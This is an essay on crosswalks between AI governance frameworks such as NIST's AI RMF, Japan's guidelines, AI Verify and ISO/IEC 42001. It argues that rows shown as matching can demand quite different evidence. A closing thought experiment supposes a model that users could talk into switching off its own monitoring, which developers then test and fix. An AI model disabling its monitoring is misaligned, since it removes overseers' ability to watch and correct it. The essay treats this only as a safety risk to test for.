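# When mapped AI safety requirements look equivalent but demand different evidence

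## Crosswalks between AI frameworks and the inference readers draw from them

A crosswalk is a table that pairs items of one framework with related items of another. Several now exist for artificial intelligence. A company that builds or sells AI may face a dozen overlapping laws and voluntary guidance documents, and it would like to know how much of the work for one will count towards another.

One of the more careful examples is *Crosswalk 2*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Japan's AI Safety Institute released in September 2024. It compares NIST's AI Risk Management Framework with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, topic by topic. The "Safety" row lists seven items from the American framework beside two passages from the main text of the Japanese guidelines and seven from the appendices. In the last column, which is for notable similarities and differences,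 the entry is "No differences noted."

A compliance officer at a company that already follows the Japanese guidelines will probably read that row quickly and conclude that the company also meets the other framework's safety requirements, because the row shows the two frameworks as matching on safety.

The text behind the codes gives some reason to doubt that the items in this row call for the same evidence. Under NIST's Measure 2.6, one of the seven American items, a system due for deployment "is demonstrated to be safe" and its remaining risk stays within what the organisation has decided to tolerate. In the first Japanese passage, from the 2024 edition of the guidelines, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications tells businesses to avoid damage to people's lives, bodies, minds and property, to make sure humans can control an AI system as necessary, and to carry out "appropriate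 risk analyses". The concern is much the same, but nothing in the Japanese passage corresponds to "demonstrated". A company could follow it conscientiously and still have no demonstration of safety to show anyone who asked for one. One of the other eight Japanese passages may fill the gap, but a reader would have to open them all to find out, and the table was meant to save that work.

A footnote to the table addresses this inference, explaining that "No differences noted" means no major conceptual difference was found and that differences may still exist. But the phrase fills the last column for 33 of the 39 topics, and few readers will still remember the footnote by the end.

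### Who publishes crosswalks, and what for

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* is a public list of tables that link NIST's framework to other documents. NIST made some of the tables. Others come from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency; Japan's AI Safety Institute; and Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), which sets technical standards. INCITS, an American standards committee, supplied several that cover international standards. Microsoft and BSA, a software trade group, each supplied one.

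Anyone may submit a crosswalk for the list. NIST's conditions are that the other document is free to use, and that the table advertises nothing and reflects NIST's own framework accurately. NIST staff check these conditions, but none of them requires the table to reflect the other document accurately. NIST also warns that a listing is not an endorsement and does not imply that either document comprehensively covers the other.

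The tables vary considerably in how much information they give. The first Singapore crosswalk, NIST (2023), sets whole categories of NIST's framework against lists of items from AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. The first category, on policies and processes for managing risk, is listed opposite items from nine headings. The next crosswalk, NIST (2025), is much finer. It covers the Generative AI Profile, a supplement to NIST's framework for systems that produce content such as text and images, and pairs single suggested actions with single AI Verify items. It consists of two columns of codes and doesn't explain how the paired items relate. One AI Verify item, Accountability 9.10.1, appears opposite nineteen NIST actions. It can hardly be equivalent to each of them, though it may well be relevant to all nineteen.

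People mostly use crosswalks to save labour. If a company has already documented how it handles incidents, a crosswalk shows where the same document might serve in a second framework. A team preparing to enter a new market can use the table to list what it still has to do. Companies also use mappings to show regulators and customers that their practices line up with recognised standards. The *AI Verify Testing Framework* page, from the foundation that oversees AI Verify, promises businesses a way to show that their AI is "Aligned with Global Standards", and presents the framework's mapping to an international standard as part of the offer.

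Some of the publishers come close to drawing the compliance officer's inference themselves. The AI Verify Foundation announced that the 2023 crosswalk would let companies use AI Verify to achieve the desired outcomes of both frameworks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the same table as a guide to how adopting one framework can help "to meet the criteria of the other". The foundation also reported that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced that the 2025 version would make it easier for businesses to "meet their AI safety obligations in both countries". Both frameworks are voluntary, so "obligations" is an odd word, but her claim that the crosswalk would make the work easier is modest and very likely true.

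Readers can easily assume that because a crosswalk makes the work easier, the work is done. AI Verify includes software that tests a model for properties such as fairness and robustness. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the 2023 crosswalk between AI Verify and NIST's framework has no rows for those tests, because NIST's framework has no testing toolkit to pair them with. The comparison therefore omits the part of AI Verify that produces measurements, although a company could still use the test results towards NIST's goals.

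### The frameworks and their legal force

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, from January 2023, divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes it as voluntary. ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation runs its AI work. Organisations adopt it by choice, and an outside body can certify that they follow it. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) lists the standard's control headings, including AI policy, internal roles, resources and impact assessment.

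AI Verify is a checklist with testing tools. It covers eleven principles, from transparency to human oversight, and a company can apply it to its own systems or have a third party do so. IMDA launched it in 2022 and extended it to generative AI in May 2025. Japan's guidelines belong with these three. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026) describes them as non-binding soft law.

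The EU AI Act is binding. The part relevant here covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and in particular the most powerful of them. The accompanying Code of Practice sets out steps a developer can take to comply with the Act. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security, but Meta declined. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains in its summary of these laws that a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other adequate means that it does.

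Three American states have enacted laws for developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models: California with SB 53, New York with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them together as laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law came first, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, credits it with inspiring the other two.

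The table below gives the legal position at the start of December 2026. The laws' thresholds and dates come from METR. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model.

| Framework | Binding? | Who it concerns | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | Any organisation that chooses to use it | January 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Any organisation that chooses to use it | 2023 |
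| AI Verify | No | Any organisation that chooses to use it | May 2022; generative AI since May 2025 |
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business | No | Businesses that develop, provide or use AI | April 2024; version 1.2 since March 2026 |
| EU AI Act (most powerful general-purpose models) | Yes | Developers using more than 10²⁵ operations, with some exceptions | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
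| EU Code of Practice | Optional to sign | Developers that sign | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Developers using more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | As in California | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | As in California | From January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |

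A mistaken inference has greater consequences when a requirement is legally binding. A crosswalk between two voluntary frameworks can mislead people for years without anyone noticing, because nobody is responsible for rejecting inadequate evidence, as someone is under a statute. In California, a large developer that fails to publish a required document or to follow its own published framework risks a penalty of up to a million dollars per violation.

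Crosswalks also go out of date, and both documents compared in the Safety row are changing. The Japanese guidelines have had new editions since the comparison, and Part 2.D, which the row cites, now has a different title. NIST is also revising its framework. According to NIST's page for the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These changes may not affect the safety items, but someone has to check whether they do.

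### Activity, claim and evidence demand

From here on, a requirement is something an organisation is expected to do or show under a law, standard or code, whether or not it is binding. A requirement can have up to three parts, and a simple case shows how they differ.

Suppose two towns have building codes that require a safe staircase in every new house. The builder must inspect the finished stairs before handing over the keys, and this activity supports the same claim in both towns, that the stairs will hold the people who use them. But the towns differ in their evidence demand, which is what someone must show, how strongly, who must produce it and who has to be satisfied. In the first town the builder signs a form, while in the second an official loads the steps with sandbags that weigh much more than any family and measures how far the steps sag.

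A crosswalk of the two building codes would rightly put their staircase rules on one row, because both cover the same activity and the same claim. But the first town asks for a signed form, and the second asks for a load test. A builder who brings only the signed form to the second town will not get a permit, even if the staircase is excellent. A builder who brings a good load test to the first town should fare better, because the test would persuade most people of what the signature is meant to certify, though the clerk may still want the form.

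Measure 2.6 contains all three elements. The activity is evaluating the system regularly for safety risks, and the claim is that the system is safe and its remaining risk is tolerable. The word "demonstrated" adds a demand for evidence, but a weak one, because the item doesn't specify who must demonstrate safety, to whom, or how convincingly. The crosswalk that Microsoft supplied for NIST's list pairs this item with four headings from ISO/IEC 42001: event logs, operation and monitoring, verification and validation, and risk assessment. These are all activities that can help show a system is safe, but a company could complete every one and find that its system is unsafe.

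IMDA's *AI Verify Testing Framework* is unusual in listing these elements separately. Each entry has an outcome, a process for reaching it, and the evidence that the process took place. These closely match claim, activity and evidence demand, although some of the "outcomes" are really activities (one is to carry out an assessment). Of the seventeen safety checks, one requires values from a technical testing tool. The other sixteen can be met with documents, mostly internal ones. Some of these are test records, and others are policies or plans.

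Crosswalks that include AI Verify also omit its evidence field. The 2025 table lists seven suggested actions under Measure 2.6. Three are matched only to Safety 4.8.1, which is about stopping a model from producing illegal or harmful content. The evidence for that check is internal documentation of the company's policies and measures against such content. Only one of the seven actions is matched to the technical testing check. A reader who follows the codes from "demonstrated to be safe" can therefore end up at a policy document, with no indication in the table that the type of evidence has changed.

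Meeting one requirement sometimes does establish that an organisation meets the other, and crosswalks would be useless if it never did. The difficulty is telling those cases from ones like the staircase with the wrong paperwork. Comparative law, the study of legal systems side by side, has worked on a version of this problem for more than a century, and two of its debates apply directly to crosswalks. Scholars disagree about whether different rules can be equivalent because they solve the same problem, which is roughly what the Safety row implies about an American text and a Japanese one. They also disagree about whether a rule copied into another legal system stays the same rule. New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's, and METR finds New York's RAISE Act so similar to California's SB 53 that its summary does not discuss the New York law separately. That is reasonable in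 a short summary, but whether a developer can treat the two laws as the same when deciding what to send New York officials depends on whether they will accept what satisfied California's.

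## What a mapped pair of requirements asserts

To argue about whether two rules are equivalent, people first need to know what relationship someone has claimed between them. Most rows of an AI crosswalk don't specify that relationship.

NIST does have a more definite vocabulary for describing mappings. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out the method NIST wants people to use when mapping other documents to its cybersecurity and privacy publications. They expect it to work for any type of information, though it doesn't govern the AI crosswalks, and the first Singapore table is four months older. The method explains what a mapped pair can mean much more fully than the AI tables do.

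Their starting complaint is that many mappings don't specify how the paired requirements are related. Suppose a table connects one standard's control on identity governance to AC-2, NIST's control on account management. A reader can't tell whether the two controls are equivalent, whether one helps to achieve the other, whether one is a component or prerequisite of the other, or whether they just overlap. A company that has put only one of them in place would have a different amount of work left in each case.

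### The relationships a mapper can record

NIST's method has four styles of mapping. A concept crosswalk records only that two items are related. A structural mapping records the hierarchy that a document already has, such as Govern 1.1 being part of GOVERN 1. This is completely objective, but it does not show whether an organisation has to achieve the part to achieve the whole.

The other two styles deal with content. In a supportive mapping, item A "supports" item B when someone can use A, alone or with other things, to achieve B "in whole or in part". Because this definition is very broad, a mapper can narrow it with one of three properties: A is an example of how to achieve B, is integral to B, or must come before it. A supportive mapping can also label two items identical (the same words), equivalent (the same meaning in different words) or contrary. A set-theory mapping treats each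 item as a collection of contents and records whether one is a subset or superset of the other, or whether the two are equal, intersect or have nothing in common.

The last column of the table below follows from these definitions, although NIST doesn't spell it out.

| Relationship of A to B | Meaning | What an organisation that meets A can conclude about B |
|---|---|---|
| Related (concept crosswalk) | Some connection exists | Nothing definite |
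| Intersects with | They overlap, and each has something extra | It meets some part of B |
| Subset of | B contains all of A and more | It meets part of B |
| Superset of | A contains all of B and more | It meets B |
| Equal, or equivalent | The two are the same, though the wording may differ | It meets B, in the respect that the mapper compared |
| Identical | The wording is exactly the same | It meets B if the words mean the same in both documents |
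| Supports (example of) | A is one way to achieve B, wholly or partly | It may meet B |
| Supports (integral to) | B is impossible without A | It meets a necessary part of B |
| Supports (precedes) | A has to come before B | It can start on B |
| Contrary | Parts of the two contradict each other | It may have trouble meeting B at all |

The compliance officer's inference is safe in only a few of these rows, and it is not safe in the top row. Both Singapore tables and the ISO/IEC 42001 table are concept crosswalks.

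Even a well-chosen label can mislead without an explanation beside it. In one example from Scarfone and colleagues, the mappers labelled a certificate authority, a component that signs digital certificates for devices, as integral to a requirement that organisations bind identities to credentials. By NIST's definition, "integral" means that nobody could meet the requirement without the component. But the mappers' explanation is conditional: if the device's credential is a certificate signed by such an authority, the certificate binds it to the device's identity. For a device with some other kind of credential, the label would be wrong. The explanation column makes this easy to spot, but the AI tables have no such column.

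Anyone can turn a supportive or set-theory mapping into a crosswalk by deleting the labels, but turning a crosswalk into either kind of mapping requires reading both documents again.

### Three grounds for comparison

In a set-theory mapping, the label means little without its rationale, which is the basis on which the mapper compared the two items. NIST allows the mapper to compare only their wording (syntactic), their meaning (semantic), or the results of carrying them out (functional).

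The relationship in NIST's own example depends on this choice. Under both PR.AC-1 in its Cybersecurity Framework and PR.AC-P1 in its Privacy Framework, an organisation issues, manages, verifies, revokes and audits identities and credentials. The first covers authorised "devices, users and processes" and the second authorised "individuals, processes, and devices". On a syntactic comparison the two intersect, because each has a word that the other lacks. On a semantic comparison they are equal, provided that "users" and "individuals" mean the same thing in both documents. If users are only some of the individuals, the first item is a subset of the second. NIST's published mapping lists the pair as semantically equal, but the word "equal" alone doesn't reveal that the result depends on how those two words were interpreted.

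The functional rationale is the most promising for questions of evidence, because carrying out a requirement often produces evidence. Whether the rationale covers that evidence depends on how broadly one reads "results". The two towns' staircase rules are functionally equal if the only result considered is a safe staircase, but they only intersect if the results also include the paperwork.

NIST's definition allows both readings, but its examples fit the first better. In one, a requirement to manage and protect physical access to assets is a functional superset of a requirement to manage physical access to data and devices. The example compares what each requirement protects and how, but not the records each would produce. A mapper following this example could in good faith enter "functional, equal" for the two staircase rules.

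The wider reading would catch the difference in paperwork, but it would still miss much of the evidence demand. Suppose both towns wanted the same load test, and one accepted the builder's own figures while the other insisted on an independent engineer. The physical results could be identical down to the last millimetre. Who has to be satisfied, and how firmly, is a condition that someone else places on the results, so a comparison of results alone won't reveal it. (Comparative lawyers also speak of "functional" equivalence, but they start from the problem that two rules are meant to solve.)

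NIST's mapping guidance lists questions that are hard to answer without good mappings, including which requirements "will be sufficiently validated across our compliance portfolio" by a given security assessment. Answering that question means judging whether the evidence is sufficient, which none of the relationship types records. The method does allow mappers to treat evidence as an item to be mapped. For example, the guidance suggests that a software developer could map its test results to the matching requirements in FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic modules. Such a mapping connects evidence to a single requirement. To compare the evidence that two requirements demand, someone would have to map test results to each and then check whether the same results served for both.

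### The GOVERN 1 row

GOVERN 1, the first category in NIST's AI framework, states that an organisation's policies, processes, procedures and practices for AI risk are "in place, transparent, and implemented effectively". The first Singapore crosswalk (NIST, 2023) lists seventeen AI Verify codes opposite this sentence. The table gives only the codes, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from AI Verify Process Checklist* (2024) supplies the text they refer to.

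The codes stand for very different tasks. A company should follow Singapore's data-protection guidance, check the quality of its data, secure its development environment, assign someone to review the model after deployment, and submit an "assessment of materiality", a written judgement of how seriously the system could affect people. For the last code, Organisational Considerations 12.1, the annex has only the words "[In development]", so reading the row as a list of equivalents would mean counting a requirement that had not yet been published.

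A reader can guess why some items are mapped to GOVERN 1 by looking at its seven subcategories. The first is about understanding legal requirements, which probably explains the data-protection guidance, and the last is about retiring AI systems safely, which probably explains a check on security at the end of a system's life. Mapping to the whole category saved work, but mapping to the subcategories would have made these reasons clear.

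Future of Privacy Forum explains that when the crosswalk table cites a whole section, the checks in that section are "relevant to achieving the relevant outcome" in NIST's framework. In NIST's later vocabulary, this relationship is "supports", with none of the three properties. Based on this row, a company that has completed the sixteen written checks can reasonably expect its records to be useful when it turns to GOVERN 1.

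A company that answers "Yes" to every AI Verify check can't conclude that it meets GOVERN 1. AI Verify deals with a particular AI system and the practices around it, whereas GOVERN 1 covers the whole organisation. A bank could complete every check for its loan-scoring model and have no policy for its chatbot. GOVERN 1 also requires practices to be implemented "effectively". AI Verify Foundation's *Complete Process Checklist* defines a "Yes" as meaning that the company has implemented the criterion and has documentary evidence of it. The company fills in the answer itself, and even an honest "Yes" shows only that the practice exists, not that it works. According to a presentation hosted by JTC 1 (2023), the joint committee of two international standards bodies, AI Verify sets no pass mark and doesn't certify systems, but is meant to help organisations demonstrate their own claims.

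The inference fails in the other direction too. A company with excellent risk policies under GOVERN 1 might still have an unsecured development environment.

Most of the codes in the row are also out of date, because IMDA renumbered the checks when it revised AI Verify in 2025. Safety 4.1.1 was the materiality assessment in 2023, but in the current edition it is a set of benchmark tests and red-teaming exercises, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful output. The evidence for it is now values from a technical tool. Of the seventeen codes in the GOVERN 1 row, three no longer exist and thirteen refer to a different check. Only Data Governance 8.3.1 still refers to roughly the same one. NIST continues to list the 2023 table, so a reader who looks up its codes in the current framework will be comparing GOVERN 1 with checks that the mappers did not intend.

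### Three rows from the ISO/IEC 42001 table

The table Microsoft supplied for ISO/IEC 42001 uses subcategories, which makes its rows easier to judge. Their quality varies considerably.

The row for Measure 2.5 is one of the better ones in NIST's table. Under this item, the organisation demonstrates that a system is valid and reliable, and documents how far that finding holds outside the conditions in which the technology was developed. The table matches it to four ISO headings: verification and validation, deployment, technical documentation, and information for users. Someone with good records under those headings probably already has most of the relevant documents. They would still need to read them to check that the system passed, because complete records can document a failed validation.

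The mapping is weaker for Measure 2.7, under which the organisation evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience. The seven ISO headings paired with it cover data, roles, consistency with other policies, impact assessment, design documentation, and objectives for development and for use. They don't include verification and validation, where one would expect to find security testing, even though the same table pairs that heading with Measure 2.6. Judging by their titles, a company could do everything under these seven headings without anyone trying to break into the system. The row may help a reader find useful background, but it gives no reason to think that an evaluation has taken place.

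The difference is harder to see in the row for Measure 1.3, which calls for people other than a system's front-line developers to take part in regular assessments. They may be independent assessors or colleagues from elsewhere in the company. One of the headings it is mapped to is the standard's internal audit programme, which also brings in people who didn't do the work. However, an internal audit of a management system examines whether the organisation is following its own routines and the standard, and the auditors may never look at how anyone measured the model's risks.

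Some entries are mistakes. Clause B.3.2 has the title "AI roles and responsibilities" in two rows and "Management review inputs" in a third, but the second title belongs to clause 9.3.2 elsewhere in the table. It is unclear which of the two clauses the mapper meant in the third row.

### Chains of mappings

Every crosswalk on NIST's list must have NIST's framework on one side. A Singaporean company that wants to know how its AI Verify records relate to Korea's guidebook will find no table for that pair on the list. It will find one from AI Verify to NIST and another from NIST to Korea, and will naturally be tempted to join them.

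It doesn't work in general, and a small example shows why. Let framework A require a red-team test (1) and an incident log (2). Framework B requires an incident log (2) and staff training (3), and framework C requires staff training (3) and a published policy (4). Then

A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3}, C = {3, 4}.

Frameworks A and B overlap because both contain the incident log, and B and C overlap because both contain staff training, but A and C share no requirements. Two accurate crosswalks, one from A to B and one from B to C, would still lead a reader to connect A with C.

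Some relationships do hold across a chain of mappings. If A contains all of B, and B contains all of C, then A contains all of C. Equality carries over too, as long as each mapper used the same rationale. If A equals B in its wording and B equals C in its results, little follows about A and C. In practice, "equal" often means that somebody judged the differences too small to matter, and over four or five steps those differences can add up to one that does.

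If requirement A supports B and B supports C, A may not support C. Technical documentation supports Measure 2.5 because half of that item is about documenting limitations. Suppose Measure 2.5 supports a third requirement, but only through its other half, the demonstration that the system is valid. Then the documentation does nothing for the third requirement. Scarfone and colleagues warn that the way A supports B may differ from the way B supports C, because each mapping has its own use case and reflects its mapper's assumptions.

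The 2023 crosswalk pairs GOVERN 1 with Data Governance 8.3.1, a check on following data rules and industry standards. AI Verify Foundation's table pairs that check with A.7, the part of ISO/IEC 42001 on data for AI systems. Chained together, these pairings suggest that GOVERN 1 corresponds to the standard's data controls. But the direct table from NIST's framework to ISO/IEC 42001 pairs none of those controls with any of the seven GOVERN 1 subcategories. The nearest entry is "Data resources", from the part of the standard on resources.

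The missing pair doesn't prove that the connection is false. NIST advises mappers to record only the strongest direct relationships, so the pair may be missing because the link is weak or because the mapper overlooked it. But someone who compared the two documents directly didn't record the link that the chain suggests, and I would give that comparison more weight than the chain.

### Crosswalks as pointers

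A fair reply to much of this is that the compliance officer who relies on the table alone has misused it. The first use NIST gives for a concept crosswalk is to point readers to more information on a topic, and NIST states that people who use unlabelled mappings still have to read both documents.

Several of the AI crosswalks fit this description. On NIST's site, the introduction to the table for two ISO standards on AI life cycles and applications describes the table only as highlighting "areas in common" and places where NIST's framework can inform readers of the standards. The revised table for ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on AI risk management, goes further. It maps only whole functions, which is very coarse, but notes in NIST's version explain whether the table includes all of a clause's parts or only some. Another note identifies the clause on communication and consultation as having no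 counterpart in NIST's framework. Because the note states this explicitly, readers can dispute it, and they might well do so, since one of the framework's categories is about engaging with the people involved in AI.

The reply is much less convincing for the Singapore tables. The 2023 table has a title, a date and two columns but no statement of purpose, although in NIST's method the stated use case is the only context a plain crosswalk can offer. The purpose was stated elsewhere. MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023), an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry, declared the two frameworks "interoperable" and promised companies greater clarity in meeting both sets of requirements, as well as lower compliance costs. Future of Privacy Forum even saw the crosswalk as a step towards "interchangeable use of frameworks". The introduction to the 2025 table, in NIST's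 published version, is more careful and describes the table as support for organisations "aligning their AI work" with both countries' recommendations. This makes the table more than a reading list, but it falls well short of promising that one set of work will satisfy both.

Users who ignore a footnote or disclaimer deserve some of the blame, but less of it if a government has told them that the table will reduce their compliance costs.

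## Functional equivalence: different rules for the same problem

Comparative lawyers call two rules functionally equivalent when they solve the same problem, even if the rules look nothing alike. A reader who takes a crosswalk row as permission to reuse old work is relying on this idea, usually without knowing it.

Contract law offers a standard example. In English law, a promise usually binds only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. German law has no such doctrine, but it requires certain contracts to take a particular form, such as a signed or notarised document. A lawyer who searched the German code for consideration would find nothing. But according to Max-EuP 2012's *Comparative Law*, an encyclopedia entry, both rules can discourage people from rushing into contracts and give some sign that a promise was serious. A lawyer who looks for rules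 with those purposes, rather than for the English term, will find the German ones fairly quickly.

Comparative lawyers disagree about how much follows when different rules address the same problem. The most defensible version of functional equivalence supports much weaker conclusions than a crosswalk reader would like.

### From Rabel to Michaels

Most accounts trace the method to Ernst Rabel, a leading comparative lawyer of the 1920s. According to *Conceptual Comparisons* (Brand, 2007), Rabel had two practical tasks in mind. The first was helping courts decide which legal category a cross-border dispute belonged to, which is difficult when one country protects widows through inheritance law and another through family law. The second was drafting a uniform law for international sales, which an institute in Rome had asked him and other scholars to do. He supposed that a common or best solution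 would emerge if everyone ignored each country's own concepts and looked only at what the law did.

The version most lawyers learn comes from Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz's textbook *An Introduction to Comparative Law*, first published in German around 1970. Brand finds three premises in it: law exists to meet social needs, the problems it has to solve are much the same everywhere, and legal systems tend to solve them in the same way. To apply the method, a researcher picks a practical problem, describes how each legal system deals with it, and then lists, explains and evaluates the similarities and differences.

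In some legal systems a buyer becomes the owner as soon as the parties agree, and in others only when the seller hands over the goods. Yet these systems resolve disputes with nearly the same results, as Michaels (2006) explains in *The Functional Method of Comparative Law*. In both, the agreement decides ownership between the buyer and seller, while the handover decides it against an outsider who knew nothing of the sale.

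Michaels nonetheless calls "the functional method" a triple misnomer, because there are several such methods, some of them aren't functional, and some scholars who claim to use one follow no recognisable method. He identifies seven concepts of function in other disciplines and finds that comparative lawyers have borrowed from all of them, even though some conflict. Some of these concepts imply that a problem produces its own solution, so every society that has accidents would have to develop the same accident law.

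His reconstruction keeps functional equivalence and drops that implication. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, he treats a legal institution as a response to a problem that a society adopted when it could have adopted another. If two countries solve the same problem differently, nobody needs to explain the difference away, and their different choices are part of what makes their legal systems distinct.

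### The point of comparison

To compare two rules, a researcher needs a third thing to compare them against, which comparative lawyers call the *tertium comparationis*. In the functional method, it is the problem that both rules address. For consideration and the German form requirements, that problem was the danger of careless promises.

Choosing the problem is hard. Tort law, for example, allows an injured person to sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury, but Michaels asks how anyone knows which problem this solves. It might deter carelessness, compensate victims, or give effect to certain values, or it might not work very well at anything. It is also unclear whether a rule's function is what its makers intended or what it actually does. Rabel said it was both, an answer Michaels finds somewhat opaque.

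How specifically the problem is defined also matters. "Keeping society stable" is so abstract that nearly every law addresses it, so comparing laws on that basis reveals little. "Protecting shareholders" is specific enough to be useful, but the problem does not arise in a society without capital markets. When a specific problem has no counterpart abroad, Michaels suggests moving to a more general one and looking for whatever takes the specific problem's place there.

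The legal scholar Julie de Coninck suggested that facts about human behaviour could help settle the choice. She used the endowment effect, which is people's tendency to value an object more once they possess it, to support the idea that possession matters when the law assigns ownership. In his reply, *Explanation and Interpretation in Functionalist Comparative Law*, Michaels (2010) pointed out that the same finding could justify the opposite rule. If people cling to what they hold, useful sales may never happen, and the law might sensibly give possession less protection. For example, someone who has borrowed a bicycle may come to feel that it is theirs, but the owner can still claim it back.

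Someone has to decide which problem the law should solve, and people can reasonably disagree. The behavioural finding, even if it is sound, does not settle that question. A researcher therefore infers functional equivalence after choosing a problem, rather than observing it directly in the two texts.

### The presumption of similarity

Zweigert also advised researchers to presume similarity, a principle lawyers call the *praesumptio similitudinis*. He reasoned that societies face similar needs, and that a society that survives must have some institution that meets them. A researcher who finds no equivalent abroad should therefore check whether the original question was purely functional and whether the search was wide enough. Brand uses a passage from the textbook to show that this advice is one-sided, since researchers who find great differences should look again, while those who find similar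 results "can rest content".

Michaels thinks that perhaps no statement in the history of comparative law has attracted more criticism. He answers three objections.

Some critics complain that the presumption of similarity makes researchers seek confirmation. Karl Popper held that a researcher should try to refute a hypothesis, but here the researcher stops as soon as the evidence agrees with it. Anyone who double-checks only the differences will find too many similarities. Michaels replies that a presumption of difference would just swap the rule and the exception. He also argues that the method needs the presumption of similarity. If researchers compare only institutions that answer the same problem, those institutions must be alike in that respect. He concedes that this is a tautology, but considers it harmless as long as the researcher offers an interpretation, which others may contest,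 and not a scientific finding.

Other critics consider the presumption of similarity biased and argue that researchers should be neutral between similarity and difference, or even favour difference. Michaels replies that Zweigert's generation wrote after a war whose supporters had claimed that the differences between peoples were insurmountable, and that ordinary lawyers of the time assumed foreign law was alien. The presumption countered this prejudice. That explains why sensible people adopted it, but it is a weaker reason for keeping it now.

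The remaining objection is that similarities appear only after the researcher strips away the context that gives each rule its meaning. (Pierre Legrand takes this criticism much further in his work on copied rules.) Michaels answers with his most useful example. Tort law and insurance can both compensate accident victims, one through a lawsuit against the person at fault and the other through a claim on an insurer. Michaels calls this "functional equivalence" rather than similarity, because the two differ in almost everything else: how far they deter carelessness, whether they create work for judges or for insurers, how readily people sue, and how much people come to expect others to look after them.

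On this view, the researcher asserts only that the two institutions solve one chosen problem, and leaves all their differences in place. Michaels adds that it would be wrong to call tort law and insurance "really" the same, because a society that chose one decided against the other.

These replies are persuasive, but they leave the presumption much weaker than Zweigert seems to have wanted. They reduce it to the claim that two rules a researcher has picked out as answers to one problem do both answer it. A scholar who wants to understand foreign law can work with that claim, but a company that wants to skip a set of safety tests needs to know considerably more.

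### Why equivalence doesn't rank laws

Rabel and Zweigert hoped that comparison would help lawmakers find better law and unify it. Michaels concludes that the method is poorly suited to both tasks, although it is good for understanding and comparing laws.

He illustrates this with car accidents, which New Zealand handles through an insurance system and England through tort law. New Zealand's system arguably compensates victims better because it costs less to run, while England's arguably deters careless driving better because drivers who may face a lawsuit have more reason to take care. But New Zealand may deter careless drivers by other means, perhaps criminal law. Criminal trials are expensive and fill up the courts, so the researcher has to take that into account too, and ends up comparing two entire legal systems instead of two rules.

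He also argues, more formally, that "equivalent" means "of equal value", so a researcher who has used a function to establish that two laws are equivalent can't use the same function to show that one is better. Ranking them requires another standard, such as their cost or their effect on other problems. His own example doesn't quite fit this argument, because he ranks New Zealand's law above England's on compensation, the function for which insurance and tort law are supposed to be equivalent. In practice, people call two rules equivalent even when one does the job noticeably better.

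Lawyers had assumed that different laws would be easy to unify if they already produced similar results. Michaels agrees that it might be easier, but he thinks it would also be less worthwhile. Lawyers would have to learn new rules that do what the old ones did, and a new rule can upset the balance between the rules around it. EU law often avoids these problems by using directives, which oblige member states to achieve a result but let them choose the legal form, so their laws end up functionally equivalent without being alike.

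Brand is less charitable and attributes the method's dominance to a lack of alternatives. He points out that the other social sciences began to abandon functionalism in the 1970s and proposes a replacement built on carefully defined concepts. Even on Michaels's more favourable view, functional equivalence alone cannot show that a rule is good enough.

### The inference behind reliance on a crosswalk

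The compliance officer who reads the Safety row and stops there is reasoning roughly like this:

1. Requirement A and requirement B answer the same problem.
2. Both answer it adequately.
3. So an organisation that has satisfied A may treat B as satisfied too.

Functional comparison can support the claim that two requirements address the same problem, but only if someone has named the problem. The crosswalk between NIST's framework and Japan's guidelines names it only in the row's heading, "Safety", which is about as broad as "keeping society stable". Nearly every AI framework covers safety, so a match at that level reveals very little.

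A safety requirement can reduce a risk, and it can also give an outsider, such as a regulator or a customer, reason to believe that the developer has reduced it. Under NIST's "functional" rationale for comparing requirements, the mapper decides which of these results to count. This choice is easy to miss when the problem is described broadly.

The two functions are easy to confuse because the same work often serves both, but a thought experiment can separate them. Suppose two developers, Alder and Rowan, each suspect that a user could talk their new model into switching off its own monitoring. Each team spends six weeks running the same 400 tests, finds the same weakness, retrains the model and runs the tests again. The finished models behave identically and carry the same remaining risk.

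Alder and Rowan differ only in their records. For every test, Alder has kept the prompt, the output, the model version and the name of the person who judged the result. Rowan's engineers talked through the results at their desks and deleted the outputs every Friday to save space.

An outsider now asks each company whether its model is safe in this respect. Alder hands over its files. The outsider picks thirty tests, has them rerun, and sees that the failures recorded before the retraining no longer occur. Rowan's director writes a letter explaining that the team tested the model thoroughly and fixed what it found. The letter is true, but a third developer that had run no tests could send the same one, and the outsider couldn't tell which letter was true.

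Alder and Rowan are equivalent if the function of the requirement is to reduce the risk, but not if it is to give an outsider reason to believe that the risk is lower, even though their models are equally safe. Two requirements can differ in the same way. Both companies would satisfy a requirement to run the tests, but only Alder would satisfy a requirement to run tests that an outsider can check. A mapper who had risk reduction in mind could correctly pair these requirements as functionally equivalent, and a reader at Rowan could then wrongly conclude that the company meets both.

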